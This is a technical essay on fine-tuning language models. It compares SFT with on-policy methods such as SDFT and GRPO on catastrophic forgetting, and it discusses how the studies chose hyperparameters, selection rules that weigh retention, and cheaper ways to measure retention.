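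SDFT depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. A three-billion-parameter model did worse on chemistry with SDFT than with SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues also had difficulty using SDFT to teach a model a very different way of answering, such as writing out its reasoning, which it had not done before.

### How the studies chose their SFT settings

| Study | Learning rates for SFT | Basis of the comparison |
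|---|---|---|
| *RL's Razor* | Five, from 0.00001 to 0.00009 | Best combinations of target score and retention |
| Chen and colleagues | One for each model size | Fixed recipe |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, on SDFT | 0.000005, 0.00001 and 0.00005 | Highest target score on validation questions |
| Lai and colleagues | 0.00001 | Fixed recipe |

Only *RL's Razor* took retention into account when comparing the methods. It trained models with many settings and drew a curve through those with the best trade-offs between the target task and earlier benchmarks. Lai and colleagues set the learning rate for reinforcement learning at a tenth of the rate for SFT. The same learning rate can affect methods differently, so the two rates needn't match, but with only one setting per method, nobody can tell how much of the difference in results comes from the method.

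Chen and colleagues tested a lower learning rate for SFT on the starting model's own answers, comparing 0.0001 with 0.00001 for two and ten epochs. The lower rate caused less forgetting but didn't reach the same target score, even with more epochs. They concluded that SFT has to trade target score against retention, but a rate between these two might have done better.

Their simulation has a similar gap. It represents a model's outputs as two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, and training moves the second towards its target. The SFT version damaged the old curve at a learning rate of 0.15 and failed to reach the target at 0.01, the rate that worked for the on-policy version. The researchers did not try any rate in between. When the model had only one curve, the SFT version forgot slightly less than the on-policy version.

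### The Llama reruns

Joshi and colleagues repeated four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons. They ran SFT with the learning rate from the released training script, then changed only the learning rate and batch size to find a run that retained more. The script used a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.00005 for the 8B model or 0.0001 for the 1B model. For the 8B model, the lower-rate runs used 0.00001 with a batch size of 16 on MMLU and 0.000005 with a batch size of 32 on IFEval. For the 1B model, they used 0.00002 with a batch size of 16 on both tasks.

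The table shows points gained on the target task and points lost on five other tasks, averaged over three seeds. A negative loss means the score improved.

| Model and target task | SFT, script: gain | SFT, script: loss | SFT, gentler: gain | SFT, gentler: loss | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 9.34 | 33.00 | 12.13 | −0.55 | 11.95 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 22.56 | 25.92 | 18.16 | 1.60 | 21.39 | 1.97 |
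| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 4.32 | 24.00 | 6.23 | 2.72 | 8.65 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 26.25 | 20.77 | 24.61 | 3.88 | 21.60 | 0.26 |

The 1B results follow the same pattern as the 8B ones. On MMLU, the SFT run with the higher target score also had less forgetting, so the heavy forgetting came from the fixed recipe. On IFEval, selecting by target score alone would have meant keeping the models with more forgetting. For the 1B model, this would have gained 1.6 points on the target task and lost almost 17 points of retention.

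If we subtract the loss from the gain, GRPO beats the script's SFT runs by 16 to 34 points. Compared with the gentler SFT runs, GRPO is 2.0 points behind on MMLU and 2.9 ahead on IFEval for the 8B model, and 5.1 ahead on MMLU and 0.6 ahead on IFEval for the 1B model. Tuning SFT therefore removes most of GRPO's apparent advantage. The remaining advantage is clearest for the 1B model on MMLU, because GRPO both gained more and lost less.

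It is not certain which SFT settings Chen and colleagues used. Their paper lists a learning rate of 0.000005 for the larger models, but the script uses 0.00005. The script's rate reproduced heavy forgetting, while the lower rate caused a loss of only 1.6 points in the IFEval rerun. The published results therefore seem more likely to have come from the higher rate, although the batch sizes also differed.

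Joshi and colleagues left out Countdown, where GRPO had its largest lead, because the released SFT examples contain no written reasoning. That lack of reasoning may be a separate reason SFT did so badly there. After Countdown training, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of conversation, fell from 41.6% to zero with SFT but was 42.0% with reinforcement learning. The SFT model may have learned to give bare equations instead of ordinary replies. A lower learning rate might reduce that damage, but examples without reasoning would still be a poor way to teach the puzzle.

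### SFT and SDFT under the same selection rules

The comparison with SDFT is more systematic, because Joshi and colleagues ran a full sweep for both methods. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B in percentage points. The last two columns give the largest gain with at most two or three points of forgetting.

| Target task | Method | Joint rule: gain | Joint rule: forgetting | Target-only: gain | Target-only: forgetting | Gain, 2-point limit | Gain, 3-point limit |
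|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | SFT | 34.6 | 1.4 | 36.8 | 8.5 | 34.6 | 35.6 |
| Science | SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 | 38.3 | 6.4 | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| ToolUse | SFT | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.8 | 25.1 | 28.5 |
| ToolUse | SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 | 28.5 | 2.1 | 27.1 | 28.5 |
| Bar exam | SFT | 23.3 | 9.9 | 23.3 | 9.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Bar exam | SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 | 26.8 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 18.5 |

On Science, SDFT forgets less than SFT when the developer chooses settings by target score alone, losing 6.4 points compared with 8.5. Under the joint rule, SDFT forgets more, losing 3.2 points compared with 1.4, although it also gains more on the target task.

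SDFT does better than SFT on the bar exam. With a three-point limit on forgetting, SDFT gains 18.5 points and SFT gains 7.3. The size of the advantage depends heavily on the limit, and at two points the gains are 8.6 and 7.3. SDFT is also better under the joint rule, gaining more and forgetting about half as much. After bar-exam training, the SFT model lost 19 points on MATH and the SDFT model lost only two, though both lost about 23 on IFEval. Many of the bar-exam test questions are reworded training questions, so the target score partly measures recall of the training data.

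Tuning for retention can narrow or widen the gap between the methods. SDFT's lead on Science, measured by gain minus forgetting, falls from 3.6 points under target-only selection to 0.6 under the joint rule. On the bar exam, its lead grows from 4.9 to 7.9 because only SDFT has a gentler run with almost the same target score as its top-scoring run.

SDFT settings also need to be chosen with retention in mind. On the bar exam, choosing by target score alone improves SDFT's gain by 0.1 points but adds 3.1 points of forgetting. High learning rates can also cause catastrophic forgetting with SDFT, but the range between mild and catastrophic forgetting is wider than with SFT. A developer who can't measure retention is therefore somewhat safer with SDFT.

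That advantage does not extend to every safety measure. In the runs chosen by the joint rule, the SFT models resisted jailbreaks better on Science (18.0% against 13.4%) and ToolUse (17.6% against 15.8%), while the SDFT model was slightly better on the bar exam. The starting model scored 21.5% on jailbreak resistance. The pattern was the same for the larger Qwen2.5-14B, even though its SDFT models had a clear overall advantage on the bar exam.

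### How fair the rebuttal is

Joshi and colleagues searched for SFT settings that retained more, but ran GRPO with only one set of settings for each model and task. The reruns therefore show that SFT can learn these tasks with little forgetting, but not which method is best after equal tuning. GRPO was ahead in three of the four cases and might have done better with its own search. Its 8B results on MMLU also varied by 3.9 points between seeds, so its 0.2-point deficit in target gain there is too small to show a real difference.

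In the comparison with SDFT, the imbalance in the number of candidates favours the on-policy method. Joshi and colleagues tried two values of SDFT's extra setting, $\alpha$, which gave SDFT 42 candidates and SFT 21. Having more candidates raises the best validation score partly by luck. If all candidates were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of one point, the best of 42 would look about 0.3 points better than the best of 21. That difference is too small to explain the bar-exam result, where the researchers also reported scores on separate test questions. It is closer to the 0.6-point lead on ToolUse, where they used the same questions for selection and reporting. The original SDFT study had a larger imbalance, with 54 possible combinations for SDFT and 18 for SFT.

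SDFT also takes more resources than SFT because the student model has to generate an answer before it can learn. Shenfeld and colleagues estimate that it takes about 2.5 times as much computation and four times as long to train. Joshi and colleagues estimate that it takes 1.9 times the resources for training alone and 1.3 times when evaluation is included. Their SDFT sweep has twice as many candidates as their SFT sweep, so it would take about 2.6 times the resources, including evaluation. A developer with a fixed budget could use the difference to test more SFT settings.

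*RL's Razor* provides the strongest evidence that the rebuttal does not refute. Its listed settings allow 80 combinations for SFT and only ten for GRPO, so a narrower search for SFT can't explain the result. Joshi and colleagues did not repeat those experiments. On chemistry, the two studies may not disagree much, since *RL's Razor* reports the worst forgetting when SFT approaches its highest accuracy, and Joshi and colleagues also found that gaining the last few points of accuracy caused heavy forgetting. The mathematics results are harder to reconcile, because even small gains with SFT came with large losses in other capabilities. The SFT examples for mathematics were solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and training lasted one or two epochs. Some of the loss could be the temporary decline that Ren and colleagues saw early in training on long solutions, though they used a larger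 base model.

SDFT also did better in one experiment where SFT lowered the target-task score. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, on medical answers without written reasoning. SFT lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses, while SDFT raised its accuracy to 43.7%. A low enough learning rate would have prevented most of the decline with SFT, but to match SDFT, SFT would also have had to raise accuracy 12.5 points above its starting level.

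### What a fair comparison requires

To compare methods fairly, researchers should search over settings separately for each one. A learning rate that suits one method can be far too low for another, as the LoRA results on MedCalc showed. The learning rates should range from ones at which the model barely learns to ones at which it clearly breaks, with several values in between. If the best run is at the edge of the range, the researchers need to extend it. They should also vary the number of epochs, so that the model has time to learn at low rates.

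The researchers then need to apply the same selection rule to every method. One rule is rarely enough, because the ranking of methods on Science depends on how much forgetting a developer will accept. A curve showing the best retention at each level of target gain would let readers apply their own limit on forgetting. For the final results, the researchers need to use questions that were not used to choose the settings, run several seeds and report a separate safety score.

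The methods should also have equal search budgets, measured both by number of candidate settings and by computing time. Equal numbers of candidates favour the method that takes more computing time per candidate, while equal computing time lets the other method try more settings. Reporting both comparisons would show whether on-policy training is worth the extra computing time to a developer who could use that time to tune SFT instead.

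## Selection rules that count retention

On Science, SFT forgot more than SDFT when Joshi and colleagues chose settings by target score alone, and less when they also counted retention. A developer therefore has to choose the selection rule as carefully as the settings. Any rule that counts retention needs two numbers for each combination of settings $\lambda$. One is the forgetting, written $F(\lambda)$ from here on, and the other is the gain on the target task:

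$$G(\lambda) = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{target}}(\theta_\lambda) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{target}}(\theta_0)$$

where $\theta_0$ and $\theta_\lambda$ are the weights before and after training.

### Joint utility and the weighted sum

The simplest is the joint rule from the earlier comparisons, which keeps the combination with the largest gain minus forgetting. Joshi and colleagues call this difference joint utility:

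$$\lambda_{\text{joint}} = \arg\max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \; \left[ G(\lambda) - F(\lambda) \right]$$

All candidates start from the same model, so adding the target accuracy to the average prior accuracy gives the same ranking. The rule has no extra number to set, so it is convenient for comparing training methods. It is also a reasonable first choice for a general assistant if the target task matters about as much as everything else the model does.

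The rule does fix an exchange rate, however, at one target point for one point of average prior capability. A weighted sum lets the developer change that rate:

$$\lambda_{w} = \arg\max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \; \left[ G(\lambda) - w\,F(\lambda) \right]$$

The weight $w$ is the number of target points the developer would give up to keep one point of prior capability. Setting $w=1$ gives joint utility, and $w=0$ gives target-only selection. A weighted sum suits a developer who can say roughly how much prior capability is worth.

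The Science result shows which weights would justify target-only selection. The run with the best target score gained 2.2 points more than the jointly selected run and forgot 7.1 points more, so it has the higher weighted sum only if

$$2.2 > 7.1\,w, \quad \text{that is,} \quad w < 0.31$$

Choosing by target score alone is therefore right only if a point of prior capability is worth less than about 0.31 of a target point. This break-even weight is rough because the 2.2-point lead comes from 407 questions. It would be 0.62 if the true lead were twice as large, and zero if there were no true lead.

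Other candidates can lower the break-even weight. The SFT run chosen under a three-point limit on forgetting gained 35.6 points. If it forgot the full three points, the run with the best target score would gain 1.2 points more and forget 5.5 points more, which is worthwhile only if $w$ is below about 0.22.

On the bar exam, joint utility and target-only selection picked the same run, but giving retention more weight could change that. The best run that forgot no more than two points gained 16 points less on the target task than the run both rules picked, and forgot at least 7.9 points less. A developer who values one point of prior capability at more than two target points should prefer the run that forgot less.

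*Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning (2022)*, an overview of searches with several goals, notes that such weights are hard to choose well without extensive knowledge of the problem. The developer may find it easier to calculate the weight at which the two leading candidates score equally, and then decide only whether prior capability should count for more or less than that.

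### A forgetting budget

Some developers have a requirement instead of an exchange rate. A company that updates an assistant its customers already use might accept a loss of two points but no more. The rule for this case, which Joshi and colleagues also use, takes the largest gain within a forgetting budget $\varepsilon$:

$$\lambda_{\varepsilon} = \arg\max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \; G(\lambda) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(\lambda) \le \varepsilon$$

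Optimisation researchers call this $\varepsilon$-constraint scalarization, because it reduces several goals to one goal with limits. According to *Data-driven Science and Machine Learning Methods in Laser-Plasma Physics* (2022), such techniques build an explicit bias into the search, and finding suitable limits may take several searches.

A budget rules out a candidate even if it is only just over the limit. On ToolUse, the best SFT run within a two-point budget gained 25.1 points. Another run gained 28.5, or 3.4 points more, but was excluded because it forgot 2.8 points, 0.8 over the limit. A developer who sets a budget in advance should therefore look at the candidates just beyond it before choosing.

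### The Pareto set

A team that can't agree on a weight or a budget can first remove the settings that nobody should want. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on both gain and forgetting and better on one of them. The settings that no other setting dominates form the Pareto set:

$$\Lambda_P = \left\{ \lambda \in \Lambda : \text{no } \lambda' \in \Lambda \text{ dominates } \lambda \right\}$$

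The team can then discuss actual candidates instead of abstract weights. *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization* (2019) describes computing the Pareto set first and stating preferences afterwards. The Pareto set also suits researchers whose readers have different needs.

Sometimes the set has only one member. In the five-rate C-STANCE sweep, the lowest learning rate had both the largest gain and the least forgetting, so joint utility, any positive weight and any budget it meets would all select it. There is a choice to make only when the candidates with higher gains also forget more.

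A weighted sum can miss some members of the Pareto set. Suppose that three settings have the following results:

| Setting | Gain | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 1 |
| B | 32 | 4 |
| C | 38 | 7 |

None of the settings dominates another. B has a higher weighted sum than A only if $w$ is below 0.67, and a higher one than C only if $w$ is above 2. No weight meets both conditions, so a weighted sum never selects B, but a budget of five points does. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) gives the general result that a weighted sum finds only the Pareto points on the convex hull, the outer boundary formed by straight lines between candidates. B is not on that boundary because it lies inside the line from A to C.

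Measurement noise can also put the wrong settings in the set. A run that gets a high target score by chance is hard to dominate, however much it forgets. If two target scores differ by less than the variation between seeds, the developer should treat them as equal and drop the run that forgets more.

### What the average hides

All these rules rely on $F$, an average that can hide large losses. The table gives the full Science results for the runs that joint utility selected. Results for the starting model are in percent, and those for the trained models are changes in percentage points.

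| Capability | Starting model | SFT: change | SDFT: change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.76 | −0.28 | −0.38 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 61.99 | −0.63 | −1.04 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 70.96 | +1.71 | +1.78 |
| TruthfulQA (popular falsehoods) | 47.86 | −2.45 | −1.14 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.26 | −9.03 | −15.59 |
| Programming | 60.09 | +5.82 | +2.06 |
| MATH | 72.26 | −2.07 | −2.07 |
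| WildJailbreak (resistance to jailbreaks) | 21.54 | −3.56 | −8.10 |
| WildGuardTest (refusal of harmful requests) | 77.22 | −2.09 | −4.27 |
| **Average** | 61.88 | −1.40 | −3.19 |

The SFT run loses 1.40 points on average, so it stays within a two-point limit even though it has lost about a sixth of its resistance to jailbreaks. In that average, the gain in programming offsets more than half of the IFEval loss, but this does not help a user who needs replies in a fixed format and never asks for code.

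Averaging also changes how much each ability counts. With nine equally weighted categories, joint utility lets a one-point gain on chemistry offset a nine-point loss on refusing harmful requests. Few developers would choose that tradeoff if asked directly.

One remedy is to count only the losses. The SFT run's average loss would then be 2.23 points, exceeding the two-point budget. This rule is stricter than it looks, because random error lowers some scores even when nothing has changed, and the scores it raises no longer offset those drops.

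The choice of benchmarks also acts as a weighting, because adding more multiple-choice tests to the suite would make the same damage look smaller. The SFT run loses an average of 0.41 points on the four tests with fixed answer options (the first four rows) and 2.19 on the five that require a written response. At the highest learning rate in the sweep, Joshi and colleagues found losses of about 20 to 49 points on written responses, depending on the task and training method, but only 3 to 8 on fixed options.

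### Separate limits for important abilities

A developer who can't accept an offsetting gain can set a limit for each ability that matters:

$$\max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \; G(\lambda) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F_j(\lambda) \le \varepsilon_j \;\text{ for each protected ability } j$$

Safety is the clearest case for a separate limit, since better programming doesn't make up for harm to the victim of a crime that the model helped plan. The SFT run on Science would fail a two-point limit on either safety test. But limiting the drop may not be enough, because the starting model resists only 21.54% of the jailbreak tests, and a model that loses just two points is still poorly protected. A public service may also need a minimum safety score and a judge that works reliably on the trained model's replies.

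The retention limit that matters most can differ between models. For Qwen2.5-7B, selecting by joint utility gave six runs, one for each combination of three tasks and two methods, and all six lost more than five points on IFEval. For Qwen2.5-14B, the three SFT runs lost less than five points on IFEval, but all six runs lost between 6 and 18 points on WildJailbreak. A developer who set a limit only on instruction-following loss, because that loss was the largest in the smaller model, would have missed the drop on WildJailbreak.

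Small validation sets make a strict limit for every benchmark unworkable. Joshi and colleagues used 250 to 503 validation questions per category. Suppose each of nine benchmarks has 300 questions, and training changes whether the model is right on a tenth of them, with equal numbers of gains and losses. The true change on each benchmark is zero, but the measured change has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If no benchmark may drop by more than two points, this harmless setting passes all nine only about 27% of the time. It would almost always pass a two-point limit on the average drop, which has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

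Settings that should fail can also pass, which is just as much of a problem. A setting with a true four-point loss on one test would still pass that test's two-point limit about 14% of the time. If the developer then chooses the setting with the highest target score among all those that passed, that setting may have passed by luck.

Statistical tests can control this second kind of error. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes procedures that certify a set of settings, all of which meet every limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%. But the set can be small or even empty when there are many candidates and limits. The common Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of candidates. With 21 candidates and the 300-question test above, certifying that the loss is below five points would require the model to score slightly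 better than it did before training.

Pareto testing reduces the number of candidates that need a test. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) splits the validation data in two. One half is used to estimate the Pareto set and order its members, and the other half to test them in that order until one fails. Because the order is fixed beforehand, each test can use the full 5% significance level. In the example, this would leave 150 questions for testing, and a setting could pass with a measured loss of up to about 0.75 points. That is an improvement over the Bonferroni correction, but still far below the five-point limit.

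For most developers, it makes more sense to set limits only for safety and the few abilities essential to the product, use larger tests for those, and rely on the average for everything else.

### Answers lost and answers gained

Gains can hide losses within a single benchmark too. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* compares Qwen3-4B's answers on four other benchmarks before and after training on 256 medical exam questions. Over two seeds, 3.56% of the answers changed from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore rose by 0.05 percentage points, although on a benchmark of 512 questions the model got about 18 wrong that it had answered correctly before training.

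Paired retention makes such losses visible by following each question separately. If the starting model answers $C_j$ questions on benchmark $j$ correctly and the trained model gets $L_j$ of those wrong, then

$$\text{Retention}_j = 1 - \frac{L_j}{C_j}$$

Accuracy after fine-tuning also counts questions the model newly answers correctly, so a developer can't calculate retention from the accuracy figures before and after. The developer has to save the result for every question. The measure is also unreliable when the starting model got few questions right. For one comparison, the researchers excluded benchmarks on which the starting model had fewer than 200 correct answers.

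Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue for counting losses separately from gains because one piece of knowledge doesn't replace another. A model that forgets one American president and learns a different one has the same accuracy, but a user who asks about the first president gets a wrong answer. The researchers compared almost 30 trained models with their starting versions. Instruction tuning brought considerable gains in mathematics, while the losses were largest in culture and general knowledge, a pattern that an overall average would hide.

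Some of the changed answers are only guesses. On a test with $k$ options, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, and they estimate the share of questions that change from right to wrong by chance as

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,\left(1-a_{\text{after}}\right)$$

where $a$ is accuracy as a fraction. They subtract this from the measured share. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on a four-option test and 10% of the answers were lost, the formula attributes two points to chance and leaves 8%. (Their own worked example puts the result at about 6%, which doesn't match the formula.)

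Random sampling can also change answers, and Harmon and colleagues ran their tests at a temperature of 0.6. A developer who uses sampling should test the starting model twice to see how many answers change without any training.

Paired retention suits a product whose users already depend on particular answers, such as a support assistant that a company has checked question by question. For other products it can be too conservative because it doesn't count corrected mistakes, and a model that gets ten more answers wrong but corrects a hundred is usually an improvement.

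### Earlier rules from continual learning

Researchers in continual learning, who train one model on a sequence of tasks, faced the same choice before fine-tuning language models became common. In *A continual learning survey* (2019), De Lange and colleagues objected to the usual practice of choosing settings with validation data from all the tasks. A system that really learns tasks in sequence no longer has the earlier data, so results obtained that way may be too optimistic. Their alternative has two phases and uses only data from the new task.

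The first phase looks for the most that the model can learn. It trains a copy of the model at several learning rates and records the highest validation accuracy on the new task, $A^*$. The second phase keeps that learning rate and adds a method for preventing forgetting, such as a penalty on changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The strength of the protection starts at its highest value. If the new accuracy $A$ is too low, meaning that

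$$A < (1-p)\,A^*$$

the program multiplies the strength by a factor $\alpha$ and trains again. De Lange and colleagues set $p$ to 0.2 and $\alpha$ to 0.5, so they halved the protection until the model reached at least 80% of the best accuracy. With a best accuracy of 70%, for example, the search would stop at 56%.

This rule reverses the forgetting budget. The developer limits how much target-task performance to give up, then keeps as much protection against forgetting as that limit permits. The rule suits developers who know how well the model must perform the target task, and it needs no tests of earlier abilities. *Class-incremental learning* (2020), a comparison of methods for image classification, later used the same 80% threshold, and *Relative Parameter Importance in Task-Agnostic Replay-Free Continual Learning* (2026) extended the search to two further protective settings.

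For ordinary SFT, however, the procedure has a serious weakness: it chooses the learning rate, the setting with the clearest effect on forgetting, by accuracy on the new task alone. SFT has no separate protective setting to relax in the second phase, so the procedure would amount to selecting by target-task score alone.

The threshold also causes trouble when the starting model is already fairly good. Qwen2.5-14B scored 61.9% on ToolUse before training. Even if the best settings had raised this to 75%, the 80% threshold would be 60%, and the untrained model would pass. Applying the margin to the gain, and measuring forgetting directly, avoids both problems:

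$$\min_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \; F(\lambda) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(\lambda) \ge (1-p)\,G_{\max}$$

The largest SFT gain on Science was 36.8 points, so a 10% margin would admit every run that gained at least 33.1. The jointly selected run, which gained 34.6 points with 1.4 points of forgetting, would qualify. Developers can measure forgetting this way even if a language model's training data are private, because benchmarks for its earlier abilities are public.

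Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, criticise the two-phase search because it requires extra training and adds more settings to tune. Their main complaint is that most researchers choose settings on one sequence of tasks and report results on the same sequence, although in practice nobody can rerun earlier training with better settings once the later tasks are known. Cha and Cho tuned on one dataset and applied the best settings unchanged to a different one with the same number of tasks and classes. In more than 8,000 experiments with image classifiers, most of the leading algorithms did not reach their published performance.

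Their selection rule counts retention through the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

$$H = \frac{2\,A_{\text{final}}\,A_{\text{average}}}{A_{\text{final}} + A_{\text{average}}}$$

One measure is accuracy on everything learned by the end of training. Another is the average of the accuracies measured after each task. A harmonic mean penalizes imbalance between scores. Scores of 90 and 30 have the same ordinary average as two scores of 60, but their harmonic mean is 45 instead of 60.

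Choosing settings on one set of tasks and training on another would help a developer who doesn't know what the model will have to learn next. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* uses this approach for its main comparison, with the learning rate fixed at 0.00001 before the evaluation began. But good settings may not transfer between tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B, joint utility selected SFT learning rates of 0.00003 on Science, 0.00002 on ToolUse and 0.00005 on the bar exam. Using the bar exam rate on ToolUse would therefore mean training at two and a half times the rate selected for that task.

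### Published recipes

Open reports on post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, compare models on many abilities. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a family of openly documented models whose developers searched for SFT learning rates, then trained with several random seeds and compared the results by average performance across benchmarks. They also tried averaging the weights of these models, but this didn't always beat the best single run, so they kept the best run at each model size. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) follows this practice. Its researchers swept four learning rates, two values of another setting and four dataset sizes, then trained with five seeds, kept the best result and evaluated it on eleven benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction following.

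Choosing by the average score across a suite of abilities is broader than choosing by one narrow score, but it isn't quite retention-aware selection. The developers of a general assistant want all those abilities to improve, so the whole suite is their target. The average can still hide a decline in one ability, and picking the best of several seeds selects partly for luck. Someone who fine-tunes a finished assistant on chemistry questions has a different problem, because most of the suite is unrelated to the target task.

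Commercial guidance deals with that problem more directly. *The art and science of hyperparameter optimization on Amazon Nova Forge* (2026), an AWS guide to customising Amazon's Nova models, warns that training on narrow data can overwrite general capabilities. It describes the learning rate as the most sensitive setting and recommends starting from the service's defaults. The main protection it recommends is mixing the customer's data with general examples that Amazon supplies.

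In its own experiments, the guide ranks settings by target score but also reports general benchmarks. On medical reasoning, the default learning rate of 0.00001 raised accuracy from 57.38% to 63.54%, and half that rate reached 63.33%. MMLU, IFEval and the science test GPQA showed no difference beyond noise, so retention gave no reason to prefer either rate. On a task that combines images and text, two versions of LoRA scored 68.47% and 65.77%, and AWS reports that the lower-scoring one also damaged general capabilities more. Choosing by target score alone would not have worsened retention in either comparison.

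An AWS guide advises developers to test a model on both the target task and general benchmarks before release, but to pick the SFT checkpoint by validation loss. The guide gives no weights or limits for resolving conflicts between the two sets of results, so a developer who follows it will probably notice severe damage but must decide how much is acceptable.

The choice of general benchmark also matters. AWS's *Nova Forge SDK series part 2* reports that data mixing kept MMLU close to its starting level while a measure of classification quality rose by 12 points. This is weaker evidence of retention than it appears, because MMLU is one of the tests that fine-tuning affects least, as in the damaged ToolUse run.

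### The case against counting retention

The most basic objection to joint utility is that no experiment can determine how much weight to give retention, so a finding that one method wins partly reflects the researcher's preference. Whether one more correct chemistry answer is worth slightly worse programming depends on who uses the model and for what. Percentage points on different tests also don't measure the same thing, since a point may represent one tool call on a short test or 135 questions on MMLU.

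Selecting by target score alone gives retention a weight of zero, which is an extreme preference and often an accidental one. A developer who finds it hard to choose numerical weights can compare concrete options instead. *Interactive Hyperparameter Optimization in Multi-Objective Problems via Preference Learning* (2023) describes a method in which users see pairs of Pareto sets and say which they prefer, and a function fitted to their answers then guides the search. The same idea could work for comparing individual models, provided that the people making the comparisons include someone who would be affected by the losses.

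A second objection is that retention rules can reject valuable models. On the bar exam task, limiting forgetting to three points would reduce the gain from SFT from 23.3 points to 7.3. This would be a poor choice for a firm that wants a model only to answer legal multiple-choice questions, especially if much of the forgetting is in mathematics, which its lawyers will never ask about. Such a firm can reasonably give mathematics a weight of zero.

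Giving all nine categories zero weight would be harder to justify. The shop's product classifier may almost justify it, but a legal assistant that writes replies to the public still has to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Its developer can drop most of the categories and keep limits on how much those two abilities can decline.

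## Measuring retention at an affordable cost

A developer applying any rule that counts retention has to measure forgetting for every candidate, and the work adds up quickly. Joshi and colleagues used a validation set with 3,273 questions on prior capabilities, so the 63 SFT models for each target task had to give about 206,000 answers before the researchers could choose a combination. About half of these were written responses, which a model generates token by token and a program or judge then has to check.

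Testing can take more computing than training. We can work out the difference from the cost of SDFT, which was 1.9 times that of SFT for training alone and 1.3 times with evaluation included. If SFT training costs one unit and evaluation costs $e$ units for either method, then

$$\frac{1.9+e}{1+e} = 1.3, \quad \text{so} \quad e = 2$$

Evaluation took roughly twice as much compute as training. That figure may include the 33,000 test questions behind the published results, in which case choosing settings alone would take less compute. Some capabilities that a developer wants to keep have no test.

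### Three benchmarks in place of nine

Across the Science runs, scores on most prior capabilities rose and fell together, so the nine categories overlap a lot in what they measure. Joshi and colleagues therefore repeated the selection by joint utility (gain minus forgetting) using every set of three categories instead of all nine. Of the 84 sets, 23 led to the same settings as the full suite for both SFT and SDFT.

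From those 23 they picked MMLU, MATH and WildGuardTest, which cover general knowledge, mathematics and safety. They then used only these three to choose settings for ToolUse and the bar exam. For both methods and both tasks, they chose the same settings as with all nine categories.

The result doesn't depend entirely on that one set, since 12 of the 23 sets that reproduced the full choice on Science also reproduced every choice on the other two tasks. The other 11 each lost less than 1.4 points of joint utility. But 61 of the 84 sets failed to reproduce the full choice on Science, and the researchers don't report how much utility those sets lost. A developer who picks three familiar benchmarks may end up with different settings. Finding a suitable set takes one complete sweep on a reference task, so the method saves money mainly for developers who fine-tune the same model for several tasks.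 After that sweep, they need 1,303 validation questions per model, or 40% of the original number.

Two sets of categories can lead to the same choice of run but give different measurements of forgetting. For the 7B runs selected by joint utility, the table gives the average loss, in percentage points, on the three chosen categories, the other six, and all nine.

| Target task | Method | Three chosen | Other six | All nine |
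|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | SFT | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Science | SDFT | 2.2 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| ToolUse | SFT | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| ToolUse | SDFT | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | SFT | 10.5 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| Bar exam | SDFT | 2.9 | 6.7 | 5.4 |

The SDFT run on the bar exam would have met a three-point limit on forgetting if measured only on the small set of three benchmarks, but its actual forgetting was 5.4 points. It lost 23 points on IFEval, which isn't in the set. The three benchmarks are therefore better suited to ranking candidates than to checking whether they stay within a limit.

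### Four settings in place of 21

The other way to save is to train and test fewer candidates. Joshi and colleagues propose a search based on their finding that low learning rates and small batches often retain more:

1. Start with the smallest batch size and the middle learning rate in the list. If the model forgets more than two points, continue with the lower rates, and otherwise with the higher ones. Test the middle of the remaining rates, and repeat until none are left.
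2. Take the tested combination with the highest joint utility and try the next larger batch size at the same learning rate. If utility improves, repeat the search over learning rates with that batch size. If not, stop.

Their list has seven learning rates: 0.000005, 0.00001, 0.00002, 0.00003, 0.00004, 0.00005 and 0.0001. The table uses invented scores, in percentage points, to show how the search might run.

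| Learning rate | Batch size | Gain | Forgetting | Joint utility | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 16 | 31.0 | 1.7 | 29.3 | Try higher rates |
| 0.00005 | 16 | 33.0 | 7.5 | 25.5 | Try lower rates |
| 0.00004 | 16 | 32.0 | 4.0 | 28.0 | No rates left, so try a larger batch at 0.00003 |
| 0.00003 | 32 | 29.5 | 1.6 | 27.9 | Stop and keep 0.00003 with batch size 16 |

Three tests are enough to search seven learning rates because each test rules out about half of those that remain. A fourth tests the larger batch. The larger batch brought no improvement on any of the three real tasks, so the search stopped there. It found the best SFT settings on Science and ToolUse, but on the bar exam its choice fell 2.72 points short of the best joint utility.

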